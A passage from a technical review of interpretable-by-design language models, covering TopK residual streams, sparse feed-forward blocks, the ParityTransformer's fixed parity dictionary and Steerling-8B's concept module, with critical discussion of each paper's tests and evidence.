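Semantic entropy is meant to show whether the tokens that activate a unit are related in meaning. The team selects the tokens with a high average activation, computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair, and sorts the pairs into 1,000 bins by similarity. Pairs of frequent tokens count for more. If p(b) is the weighted share of pairs in bin b, then

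H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b).

The results for the 24-layer models are:

| Measure | Dense model | TopK layers |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 9.3–9.5 in the first layers, 8–9 near the output | 6–7 |
| Semantic entropy | 4.3–4.4 | 3.0–3.7 |

The dense model's token entropy also dips sharply around layers 5 to 7. In the TopK models, both measures are lower at width 2,048 than at 1,024, and both jump in the last two layers, where the constraint is absent. Models with 8 and 16 layers follow the same pattern. The low values therefore come from the constraint.

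It is less clear whether they show that each unit stands for a single concept. Semantic entropy is low when all pairs of tokens are *equally* similar, even if none are very similar. Three unrelated words whose pairs all have a similarity of 0.05 fall into one bin and score 0. "Work", "job" and "labour", with pair similarities of, say, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, fall into three bins and score 1.58 if the pairs have equal weight. The related words therefore count as less coherent than the unrelated ones. The score also tends to be lower for units with fewer selected tokens, because they have fewer pairs to spread across bins.

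Token entropy is easier to interpret, but its definition assumes that activations are positive, and Takahashi and colleagues don't explain how they handled the negative values in a dense state. Removing small activations can also lower the entropy even if the model has learned nothing new. If a dense unit averages 3 on "work" and 1 on a hundred other words, removing everything below 2 makes it look like a pure "work" unit. Applying TopK to the trained dense model's states and recomputing the entropy would show how much this matters, but the team doesn't report such a test.

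### A rival that is easy to beat

The architecture of a dense residual stream doesn't favour its coordinates over other directions, so it gives no reason to expect them to be readable. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that training makes some of them statistically unusual. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) also finds a partial preference for the coordinates, possibly caused by Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately. However, a preferred coordinate doesn't necessarily represent a single feature.

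TopK favours the coordinates, because rotating the hidden state would change which entries are largest. This gives good reason to expect more readable units than in a dense model, and the entropy results fit that expectation.

A sparse autoencoder on the dense model would be a stronger baseline than the model's original units. In a model of images and text, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared a layer's original units with an equal number of autoencoder units. About 90 per cent of the autoencoder units scored higher for responding to a single concept. A method can therefore beat the original units and still do worse than an autoencoder.

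Takahashi and colleagues write that their models are about as interpretable as sparse autoencoders, but they never ran an autoencoder. Their shorter Japanese version, published in March 2026 without peer review, doesn't include one either. It again compares TopK units with dense coordinates and reports a semantic entropy of 3.0 to 4.0 for the TopK models. Mack and colleagues did compare built-in sparse features with an autoencoder on an equally good dense model, but their features came from parity bottlenecks, which the next section covers.

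### Steering with a single unit

To check whether the units affect the output, the team picked units with low semantic entropy and labelled each one by hand based on the tokens that activate it most. They then added a constant to one unit at every position of the text, before the TopK step. Constants between 5 and 30 had the clearest effects.

Such an addition also changes other units. Adding 5 to the first entry of the earlier example gives (5.2, 3, −1, 1.5). TopK turns this into (5.2, 3, 0, 0), zeroing the 1.5 to make room for the boosted unit. With k = 64, the loss is much smaller because only the weakest of the 64 kept units drops out.

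All the published samples continue the prompt "Once upon a time":

| Label | Layer and unit | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | two brothers, one the oldest and one the youngest |
| work | 22, 894 | a power plant and a huge engine, with much repetition |
| number | 19, 1439 | a broken string of number words |
| history | 18, 44 | what the Romans and Greeks called "primitive" |
| science | 17, 218 | scientists and a young man from Kiev |

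The history and science samples are readable and on topic. The work sample is about machinery rather than jobs, and it deteriorates into phrases such as "driven by the power of a huge drive". The number sample is incoherent. It begins "seventeen: from the five: Three from the five five" and continues that way. Of the four samples, the 2026 version omits only this one.

These samples make it plausible that single units influence what the model writes about. But the team shows only one sample per unit and doesn't count how often steering works, measure text quality, or boost a random unit as a control. The evidence is weaker than for codebooks, where Tamkin and colleagues counted how many texts mentioned the topic.

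### Following unit 894 through training

A unit keeps its index throughout training and in every layer, so researchers can follow it without matching units across training steps or layers. Takahashi and colleagues tracked how unit 894 responded to the token "work". During the first 1,000 training steps, the unit responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. Across the sparse layers, the lower end of the range of both entropies fell during training, which suggests that the most specialised units became more specialised.

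It is hard to trace a unit through training with autoencoders trained separately at each checkpoint, because unit 894 of one has nothing to do with unit 894 of the next. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it is a single network trained on several checkpoints together. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders on pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints and found shared features, such as one for the word fragment "-ists". Replacing the model's states with the crosscoder's reconstructions mostly raised the model's loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. Tracing a TopK unit avoids this error because it involves no reconstruction.

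Some of the changes in unit 894 may have little to do with learning about "work". At step 1,000, α is still 0.75, so the states are mostly dense, and the constraint isn't complete until step 4,000. The unit may have spread to more layers because the model learned more, because the constraint tightened, or both. The residual stream also passes a unit's value to the next layer unless something cancels it or 64 other units are stronger, so some agreement between layers is expected. A stable index doesn't guarantee a stable meaning. Researchers could track coordinate 894 of a dense model just as easily, but would probably learn little from it.

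### Sparsity in other parts of the network

The limit of one unit per coordinate doesn't apply inside a feed-forward block, where the intermediate vector can be much longer than the hidden state. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) applies TopK to this vector and leaves the residual stream dense. The paper's main model has five layers and hidden states of 256 numbers, and was trained on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward block has 8,192 intermediate units, usually called neurons, and at most eight can be active for each token.

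To test the neurons, they had a language model describe each one from the passages that activate it most. The model then used only this description to judge whether the neuron was active in 20 other passages. Guessing would get half of these right. Over 100 random neurons, the accuracy was 86.6 per cent for the sparse model, 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7 per cent for a dense model with equally wide blocks. Dense neurons are a fairer comparison than dense coordinates because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but this is still not a comparison with an autoencoder's features.

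A few neurons often account for most of a prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. Switching off all but 11 neurons preserves 95 per cent of that probability, while switching off only those 11 preserves 20 per cent. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to preserve 95 per cent of the original probability.

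This model can also be used to test a sparse autoencoder, because the vectors it should recover are known. Each block's output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed set of 8,192, which is the kind of structure sparse autoencoders are designed to find. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder of matching size and sparsity on one layer. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest one the autoencoder had learned was only 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input, reached 0.709. An autoencoder can therefore miss units that a model is known to use, which supports building sparsity into the model, though the test covers only one layer of a very small model.

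The same layer also illustrates superposition. When the team trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate it, each dense neuron drew 80 per cent of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded in four unrelated situations, including before words for body parts and before expressions of time.

Other projects restrict activations less severely or in a different architecture. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) proposes a language model with sparse, positive activations and examines whether its units respond to single concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) mainly restrict the connections, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They also allow only one activation in four to be non-zero inside the attention and feed-forward blocks and where these blocks read from or write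 to the residual stream, but they don't restrict the stream itself. The smallest part of the network that could do simple tasks on Python code was about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same loss.

One of these parts counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer list should dilute the average and lead the model to close the list wrongly. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had used their explanation to predict an error on inputs it wasn't fitted to, which is a stricter test than any Takahashi and colleagues applied to their units.

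## Can every layer have more features than dimensions at an affordable cost?

In the TopK models of Takahashi and colleagues, each unit is one coordinate of the hidden state, so a layer has only as many units as dimensions. A layer with more features than dimensions normally needs two large matrices, as in a sparse autoencoder. The encoder scores every feature, and the decoder stores every feature's direction.

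GPT-2 small has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. With 32 features per dimension, each layer would have 24,576 features, and each matrix would have 768 × 24,576 entries, or about 18.9 million. The two matrices would add 37.7 million parameters per layer and 453 million in all, while GPT-2 small has 124 million. The encoder would also need 18.9 million multiplications per token in each layer, compared with about 7 million for all the layer's other weights. The layer would then set nearly all the resulting scores to zero.

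Training one autoencoder on one layer of a finished model takes a manageable amount of compute, but with this many features the autoencoder can miss most of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial hidden states of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, again 32 per dimension. When some features were much more common than others, all four kinds of autoencoder they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the best recovered 43 per cent.

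The ParityTransformer, which Mack and colleagues published in July 2026, builds the wide layer into the model. A fixed rule generates the feature directions, so the model doesn't store them, and a search scores only some of the features for each token. The largest version has 1.3 billion parameters and 32,768 features per layer.

### Directions computed from a number

The design relies on the hypothesis that if a model must pass its states through a sparse bottleneck, any set of nearly orthogonal directions will lead to interpretable features. If so, the model can use whichever directions take the least compute.

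Each feature has a binary index. A small table, the seed matrix, lists which bits of the index to check for each coordinate of the feature's direction. The coordinate is +1/√d if the number of 1s among those bits is even and −1/√d if it is odd, where d is the number of dimensions.

With three bits and four dimensions, for example, the rule could check the first bit for coordinate 1, the second for coordinate 2, the first two for coordinate 3 and all three for coordinate 4. Three of the eight resulting directions are:

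| Index | Bits | Parities (1 = odd) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | (½, −½, −½, ½) |
| 4 | 100 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | (−½, ½, −½, −½) |
| 5 | 101 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | (−½, ½, −½, ½) |

In the largest model, the seed matrix has 2,048 rows of 22 bits, which is less than 6 kilobytes. A learned list of 32,768 directions would take about 134 megabytes per layer at 16 bits per number.

The small size also saves time. GPUs calculate much faster than they fetch numbers from main memory, so fetching a learned direction is only worthwhile if many tokens in a batch use it. Fetching directions for rare features would be the most wasteful, and Mack and colleagues expect most interpretable features to be rare. The seed matrix fits in the chip's fastest memory, so the GPU can compute a direction whenever a token uses it.

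One exception makes the search cheaper. The first d features don't follow the parity rule and are simply the coordinates of the hidden state.

### What the guarantee covers

Incoherence means that no two directions overlap much. For two parity directions that differ in sign at D of the d coordinates, the dot product is

1 − 2D/d.

Features 3 and 5 in the example differ at two of four coordinates, so their dot product is 0. Features 4 and 5 differ at only one, so their dot product is ½. Good directions therefore differ from each other at close to half the coordinates.

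Error-correcting codes are sets of bit strings chosen so that any two differ in many places. Mack and colleagues use one such code, an approach they credit to a suggestion from the language model Claude Opus 4.6. It produces up to d² directions, or about four million at d = 2,048. The proof relies on the fact that comparing two parity strings place by place, and writing 1 where they differ, gives another string from the same set. It is therefore enough to show that every string except the one with only zeros has nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. A bound from number theory, essentially due to André Weil, then implies that no two directions have a dot product larger in size than

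2/√d + 1/d.

This is 0.063 for d = 1,024 and 0.045 for d = 2,048.

The guarantee limits the overlap between any two features, but a token in the largest model has 48 active features. If they are equally strong, the other 47 could distort the reading of one feature by up to 2.1 times its strength (47 × 0.045). This would happen only if every overlap were at its maximum and shifted the reading in the same direction. Overlaps of typical size with random signs would mostly cancel, leaving a distortion of about 0.15 times the feature's strength.

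### Choosing the active features

The full layer is called a Deep Parity Bottleneck. It arranges the features in levels and scores a feature only if one of its "parents" in the level above is active. The version with the most features has 1,024 dimensions and three levels:

| Level | Features | Scored per token | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 1 | 31,744 | 4,096 | 32 |
| 2 | 98,304 | 8,192 | 64 |

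At level 0, the bottleneck keeps the 16 coordinates with the largest absolute values, which requires no dot products. Each of these 16 has 256 children at level 1, and the bottleneck scores all of them and keeps the best 32 overall. The children of those 32 are the candidates at level 2. The search computes 12,288 dot products in total, fewer than a tenth of the number needed to score every parity feature.

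Flipping fixed sets of bits in a parent's index gives the indices of its children. For example, flipping the last bit of 5 (101) gives 4 (100). Each set of bit flips always flips the same signs in the parent's direction, in this example only the last one. The bottleneck can therefore multiply the input by the parent's signs once, then score all the children with a single matrix that is the same for every parent in a level.

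This family tree is unrelated to meaning, so a feature for French might have parents that have nothing to do with French. If none of those parents is active, the bottleneck misses the feature, however well it matches the input. At level 1, at most 13 per cent of the features are candidates for any one token. A feature that is off may therefore not have been a candidate, although training can encourage the network to activate a suitable parent as well.

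In early experiments, up to 90 per cent of the features stopped activating during training. Mack and colleagues solved this by standardising each feature's score against its own past scores. They subtract the feature's average score and divide by its standard deviation, then activate the features whose results are furthest from zero. A feature that usually scores near zero can therefore become active with a modest score if that score is unusual for it.

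The bottleneck then multiplies each active feature's direction by its standardised score, adds the results, and rescales the sum to the length of the input vector. Positive and negative scores on the same feature usually had unrelated meanings, so the team counts them as two features when interpreting the model.

### How training reaches the features

Mack and colleagues don't explain how gradients pass through the bottleneck, but the formulas suggest that gradients flow through the scores of the active features, as in a TopK layer.

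Suppose feature 5 in the small example is the only active one, and the gradient at the output is (0.4, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of this gradient with the feature's direction is −0.2. If we ignore the standardisation and rescaling, the gradient at the input is −0.2 times the direction, or (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Inactive features pass no gradient back, so a feature that never activates can't become useful.

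The directions themselves never change. Training instead changes the rest of the network, which learns to produce states that activate useful features.

The model used in most of the interpretability tests also had two extra training terms. One rewards features whose strength varies a lot between tokens, and the other rewards outputs close to the bottleneck's input. In pilot experiments, the first raised scores on sparse probing and the second on automatic descriptions, two of the tests below. The results therefore partly reflect tuning for these tests.

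### What can bypass the bottleneck

Each MLP block receives only the bottleneck's output, but attention heads, which hold about a third of each layer's weights, still read the full residual stream, as does the final map to token scores. Mack and colleagues' statement that "subsequent computation acts only on features that survive the sparse bottleneck" is therefore true only of the MLP blocks. The bottleneck also doesn't restrict what the MLP blocks write to the stream.

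Information can therefore pass from an earlier word to the prediction through attention alone, without activating a feature. The team tried placing bottlenecks before attention. The loss was similar, but the features were harder to interpret.

Codebooks leave the opposite gap. They restrict what a block writes to the residual stream but not what it reads.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

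For comparison, the team trained autoencoders on a dense model of the same size and nearly the same loss. The dense model was trained on 3 billion tokens of text and the ParityTransformer on 20 billion, so the features may differ partly because of the training data.

The tests come from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Sparse probing measures how well one or a few features can detect a concept, such as positive sentiment. The automatic description test scores each feature's description by how well it predicts where the feature is active, as in the tests of the Sparse Transformer. The table gives the results for layer 12, including Matryoshka autoencoders, a variant with nested sets of features.

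| Test | ParityTransformer | TopK autoencoder | Matryoshka autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |

The ParityTransformer's features detect concepts slightly better but are harder to describe. They also show almost no feature absorption, in which a general feature misses some examples because a more specific feature covers them instead. Karvonen and colleagues mention a feature for words starting with S that misses an arbitrary 5 per cent of them. A fixed dictionary may help, since a specific feature can't shift its direction to absorb part of a general one.

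Autoencoders with nearly random directions also do well on such tests. Korznikov and colleagues found that, on a model with 2 billion parameters, these autoencoders scored 0.87 on automatic descriptions and 0.69 on sparse probing, while normal ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The 0.03 gap in probing is larger than the ParityTransformer's lead over the TopK autoencoder.

Mack and colleagues cite this result as a weakness of autoencoders and argue that their own features avoid it because the MLP blocks use them. The result does support their hypothesis that directions need not be fitted to the data. But an MLP block can use a feature that has no clear meaning, and the test scores can't show whether their model's features are meaningful either. Testing a ParityTransformer with random weights would show how much of its score comes from training, but they don't report such a test.

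### Editing the features

In another test, the team tried to flip the model's answer by editing as few active features as possible. In the first task, the model continues sentences such as "The nurse said that", and the edits should replace the stereotypical pronoun with the other one. In the second, the model identifies which of two named people receives an object, and in the third, it gives the end date of a war that began in a given year. Flipping the answer took fewer edits in the ParityTransformer than in the dense model with any of four kinds of autoencoder.

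The way the team counted edits favours the ParityTransformer. Replacing an active feature with a different one can count as one edit there, but it counts as two in an autoencoder, because one feature is switched off and another on.

The choice of layers may also have favoured the ParityTransformer. The team found the most influential layer by swapping activations between two prompts at every word, but then edited activations only at the last word. For pronouns and dates, they edited layer 1 of the dense model but layers 6 and 10 of the ParityTransformer. After an edit as early as layer 1, later attention blocks can still retrieve the original occupation from the word "nurse". For the task with two names, the team edited layer 11 in both models, and the difference between the models was smaller. Mack and colleagues suggest this is because the task depends mostly on attention, but the matching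 layers could also explain it. The date task also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts per run.

To test steering, the team chose 100 concepts, such as religion and war, and had GPT-4o-mini rate from 0 to 2 how strongly each generated text expressed the concept. The best average was about 0.23 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the dense model. Both scores are weak, since 0.5 means "very subtle hints" of the concept. The ParityTransformer's text stayed more fluent than the dense model's as steering became stronger. The team steered the ParityTransformer at every layer and the dense model at only one, because each worked best that way.

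The last test was whether the features could be used to trace a behaviour back to the training data. The team fine-tuned smaller ParityTransformers to write "confidential" after "deploy", then searched 12,900 documents for the 100 that produced this behaviour (0.78 per cent of the total, though the paper prints 0.078). They ranked the documents by how similar their features were to those of a text containing "deploy". The built-in features did about as well as autoencoders trained on every layer, which would take extra compute, but precision was low with both.

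### Scale and the fixed dictionary

A billion parameters is large for this kind of model but small by current standards. Mack and colleagues estimate that a ParityTransformer of this size costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an equally capable dense model. They compare this with the factor of 100 to 1,000 that Gao and colleagues estimate for weight-sparse models. Training the largest ParityTransformer cost about $640, which is affordable, but the same multiple would be a serious obstacle for a commercial model.

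It is also unclear how much the fixed dictionary reduces the model's quality. In a learned dictionary, related features such as French and Spanish can have similar directions. In the fixed dictionary, any two directions are nearly orthogonal, so the model has to represent the similarity another way, for instance with a third feature that is active for both. The team measured how fast a model with learned dictionaries would train, but not how well it would predict or how readable its features would be.

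Each comparison between designs relies on one or two trained models, and no other group appears to have reproduced the results as of early October 2026.

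## Can a model be made to predict through named concepts?

In a concept bottleneck, designers choose the concepts first and then train a unit to detect each one, whereas a ParityTransformer's features have no names until someone works out what they mean.

The original models of Koh and colleagues classify an input by first predicting a set of concepts and then predicting the answer from those concepts. For a film review, the concepts might be "good acting" and "dull plot", and the answer might be the number of stars. Text Bottleneck Models later used GPT-4 to label the concepts in a text and a linear model to predict the answer from those labels. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) labels concepts without GPT-4 and reports that its method can handle classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts.

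Sorting news stories takes only a few concepts, but a model that can write about any topic needs far more. The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts, released in February 2026. Its developer, Guide Labs, describes it in the technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The Steerling figures below are the company's own, and no outside group appears to have tested the model's interpretability as of early October 2026.

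### Where the labels come from

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts broad enough, so it built one from text. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, most about 150 tokens long. This produced about 14 million different tags. The company grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. It then dropped the incoherent clusters, had the language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. Nearly all the resulting concepts are topics, but about 80 describe tone and 38 refer to demographic groups.

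A smaller model learned to assign these concepts and then labelled the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks. Its labels are noisy. On text the labelling model had not seen, an automated judge gave its labels an average score of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present".

In a separate study of 34 concepts, eight people saw only the words most typical of a concept and rated how well various names fitted them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The result supports the automatic names, but the study didn't test whether they were given to the right chunks.

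### A model that fills in blanks

Steerling is a causal diffusion model. It learns to restore tokens that were replaced with blanks during training, as in "Alice ___ ice cream", rather than to predict the next token. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Each position can use positions on both sides of it within its block, as well as earlier blocks but not later ones, which is why the company calls the model causal. Finished blocks don't change, so the model can store its computations for them, as an ordinary language model does.

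Guide Labs chose a diffusion model partly because it predicts several words together, and a concept often spans several words. The concept module doesn't depend on diffusion, and the company also trained ordinary next-token models with it.

### Three parts of a hidden state

The module sits between the transformer's last layer and the matrix that computes the token scores. It uses two small networks, f and g, to turn the hidden state h into activations between 0 and 1:

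k = σ(f(h)) for the 33,732 named concepts,

u = σ(g(h)) for 101,196 discovered concepts.

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into that range. The discovered concepts have no labels, and the model learns them during training. Every concept also has a learned vector, Kᵢ if it is named and Uⱼ if it is discovered. The module adds up these vectors, weighted by their activations, and calls whatever is left the remainder:

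k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ, û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ, ε = h − k̂ − û.

The output layer receives k̂ + û + ε. Since it is linear, the score of a token y with output vector W_y splits into three terms:

score of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y.

A named concept contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y). Suppose h is (3, 1), the concept "finance" has the vector (2, 0) and an activation of 0.9, and one discovered concept has the vector (1, 1) and an activation of 0.5. The output vectors are (2, 1) for "stocks" and (0, 2) for "the".

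| Part | Vector | Score of "stocks" | Score of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| finance | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 | 0 |
| discovered concept | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 |
| remainder | (0.7, 0.5) | 1.9 | 1 |
| total | (3, 1) | 7 | 2 |

"Finance" therefore contributes exactly 3.6 of the 7 points for "stocks", and this contribution can be read off without estimation, as with a Backpack's sense vectors. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts are active for each token, which keeps the list of contributions readable.

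In one published example, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The named concepts that contribute most to part of the answer are "Risk and Danger" (0.017), "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011) and "Retail Speculative Trading" (0.0094). "Small Number Representations" follows closely at 0.0085. The influence is spread over many concepts, some less informative than others.

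The remainder ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts always add up to h. The finished module therefore gives the output layer the same vector it would receive without the split. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version from the same company that had no remainder and was a strict bottleneck.

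### Training the concepts

Any pressure on Steerling to use its concepts has to come from training, which minimises

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep,

with each λ set to 1. L_LM is the usual prediction loss, here for the blanked-out tokens.

The concept loss has to cope with labels that apply to a whole chunk and not to particular words. It first computes the probability that concept c occurs at least once among the chunk's tokens t:

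p_c = 1 − Πₜ (1 − k_c,t).

If a chunk has three tokens and the activations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, p_c is 0.84. The loss then compares p_c with the label y_c, which is 1 if the concept is on the chunk's list and 0 if it isn't:

L_concept = −Σ_c [y_c log p_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − p_c)].

A unit can satisfy this by activating on any one token, so the loss doesn't teach it which words express the concept.

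The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to cover what the labelled ones leave out. If k̂* is the sum of the vectors of the concepts on the chunk's list, then

L_rec = average of ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖².

The independence loss discourages the discovered concepts from repeating the named ones. For a batch of B tokens with d-dimensional states, let Φ hold the named parts and Ψ the discovered parts, each with its average subtracted. Then

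L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(B − 1)),

which is zero if the two parts have no linear correlation. They can still be related in nonlinear ways.

Guide Labs also changes what the output layer receives during training. It randomly deletes some of the remainder, at a rate of 10 per cent in the main training run and 30 per cent afterwards, so that the model can't rely on it too much. It also replaces the predicted k̂ with k̂*, the version built from the labels, always at the start of the main run and half of the time later in it. It phases this replacement out in a final stage of 150 billion tokens, called mid-training, because there are no labels when the model is in use.

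### How much passes through the remainder

The company measures the concepts' share of a prediction as

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|).

In the small example, this is 5.1/7, or 73 per cent, for "stocks". Steerling averages 87.6 per cent, so about 12 per cent passes through the remainder.

The 87.6 per cent figure combines named and discovered concepts, which Guide Labs doesn't report separately, so the named concepts could account for most of it or little of it. The formula also ignores signs. If the named concepts add 10 points to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, the concepts' share is 95 per cent, even though the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2. A contribution that raises every token's score equally also counts towards the share, although it doesn't change any probability.

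Experiments on models with 1.5 billion parameters suggest that the remainder matters more than its share of the score implies. One model, whose remainder carried about a fifth of the score, got about 36 per cent right on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending out of four. A model trained without a remainder got about 31 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the second model's gain over chance was only a little over half the first's.

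Part of the remainder's share comes from compressing the discovered concepts' vectors to save memory. The company stores them as the product of two thin matrices of rank 256, so all 101,196 vectors lie in a 256-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space. The discovered concepts can't represent anything outside that subspace. In the smaller models, the concepts' share was about 90 per cent without this compression and 80 per cent with it.

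### Do the concepts get clearer with scale?

Guide Labs reports that its models become easier to understand as they grow. Its most direct measure of this is concept alignment. For each named concept, Guide Labs multiplies the concept's vector by the output matrix to find the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well these tokens match the concept's name. For the concept "academic publishing", "ISBN" and "Penguin" would count as good matches.

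Alignment rose with training compute in a series of small models, both ordinary and diffusion. Scores varied a lot between models, and the fitted curves explain only 56 and 64 per cent of the variance. For Steerling, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of the small diffusion models, the diffusion curve predicted a score of 3.87, and the measured score was 3.77.

The forecast was good, but the improvement was small. One of the 1.5-billion-parameter models had already reached an alignment of about 3.7 after at most 30 billion tokens, while Steerling has over five times as many parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. During Steerling's main run, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and ended at 3.73. The results support a gain among small models but very little further gain at larger sizes.

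The concept loss on unseen text also fell with scale, to about 0.002 per concept, but it is low mainly because nearly every concept is absent from nearly every chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its own test. If the same holds here, a model that ignored the text and gave all 33,732 concepts the same small probability would score about 0.0023. Ismail and colleagues also measured the chance that a unit ranks a chunk with its concept above one without it. This measure isn't affected by how rare the concepts are, and it stayed flat across model sizes.

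### Steering towards a concept

To steer Steerling towards a concept, the company adds the concept's vector to the hidden state at every blank, in every layer from a certain depth onward. It scales the vector to a chosen strength, calibrated so that the largest effect on any token's score is the same for all concepts.

The test used 72 random concepts. For each, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how well it read. The harmonic mean of the two ratings is low if either one is low.

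| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main run, unsteered | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main run, concept described in prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main run, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it made the text worse. Guide Labs considered the first attempt unreliable. For about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, the module's unit for the concept stayed near zero however strongly the company steered.

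It therefore trained the model to respond. In four short phases of mid-training, it added concept vectors at words that express the concept and used two further losses. One rewards the concept's unit for activating:

L_respond = −average of log k_c.

The other rewards the model for assigning high total probability to words typical of the concept. In a shorter trial run, this training mainly taught the model to write better while being steered. It raised the quality rating from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24. The final model's combined score is no higher than the score achieved with a simple prompt before mid-training, and the company gives no score for prompting the final model.

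### Suppression and discovered concepts

Suppressing a concept takes more than subtracting its contribution. A concept raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting it also raises the scores of the tokens it had lowered. When the company subtracted a publishing concept, it removed "ISBN" and "Penguin" but promoted "problem" and "breakpoints".

Its solution is to subtract only from tokens that the concept favours. If a_v is the score the concept's direction gives token v, and s is the chosen strength, the new score is

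score of v − s · ReLU(a_v).

With s = 2, a token with a_v = 3 loses 6 points, and one with a_v = −2 keeps its score. The company also pushes the hidden state away from the concept in earlier layers. The subtraction applies whether or not the concept is active, so it works much like a soft list of banned words.

Guide Labs does not report how often suppressing a concept works. An earlier module by Ismail and colleagues could simply set a concept's activation to zero, but they show only a few examples in which an unwanted concept disappeared.

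There is equally little evidence on the discovered concepts. Ismail and colleagues present a selection of them, but neither publication measures how many have a recognisable meaning. The discovered concepts outnumber the named ones three to one, so most of the module's concepts have no tested interpretation.

### Does the named concept do the work?

If a unit called "sports" activates on sports reports, training on the labels succeeded, but the model may not use that unit to predict the words of a sports report. The unit may also carry other information, as in Guide Labs' example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. Its contribution to each score would still be computed correctly, but its name would be misleading.

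The fact that the contributions add up exactly doesn't show that the model predicts through the named concepts. Anyone could subtract a vector labelled "sports" from an ordinary model's hidden state and call the rest a remainder. The contributions would add up just as exactly, even if the vector had nothing to do with sports.

Steering provides better evidence, particularly the results from before mid-training, when the model had not yet been trained to respond to steering. Adding a concept's vector raised the average concept rating from 0.03 to 1.07, which means many of these vectors had acquired a meaning close to their names. But the added vector also passes through the residual stream to the output layer, where it directly raises the scores of related words, so the text can change even if the concept's unit has no effect.

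Another experiment partly supports the objection. The company trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and phased out the label-based k̂* early, so the output layer soon received only the model's own concept predictions. Alignment stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 in the standard version, yet the two models predicted text equally well. The match between vectors and names evidently comes from feeding the labels to the output layer, and the model can predict text well without that match.

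Guide Labs presents alignment as emerging without direct training, because no loss in the main run ties a concept's vector to particular words. But the replacement gives training a fairly direct way to produce it. Whenever a chunk is labelled "sports", the vector for "sports" goes into the output layer, and the prediction loss adjusts it to favour the words in that chunk.

Ismail and colleagues also found that classifiers detected concepts more accurately from the concept part of the state than from the rest. This shows where the information is, but a model can contain information without using it, as Guide Labs itself argues in criticizing such classifiers.

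A more direct test would set k̂ to zero, hold û and ε fixed, and measure how much worse the model predicts. Removing one concept at a time would show whether losing "sports" harms predictions on sports reports more than on recipes, and more than losing a random concept does. Neither publication reports such a test, although the module makes it easy to run.

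## How does a model select its evidence before it predicts?

Steerling reads the whole text and splits its final hidden state into concepts. A rationale model first selects part of the text, then predicts from that part alone. In the standard version, which Lei and colleagues proposed in 2016, one network (the "generator") selects the text and another (the "encoder") makes the prediction. These models rate or classify text but don't write it.

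### An objective for short, connected evidence

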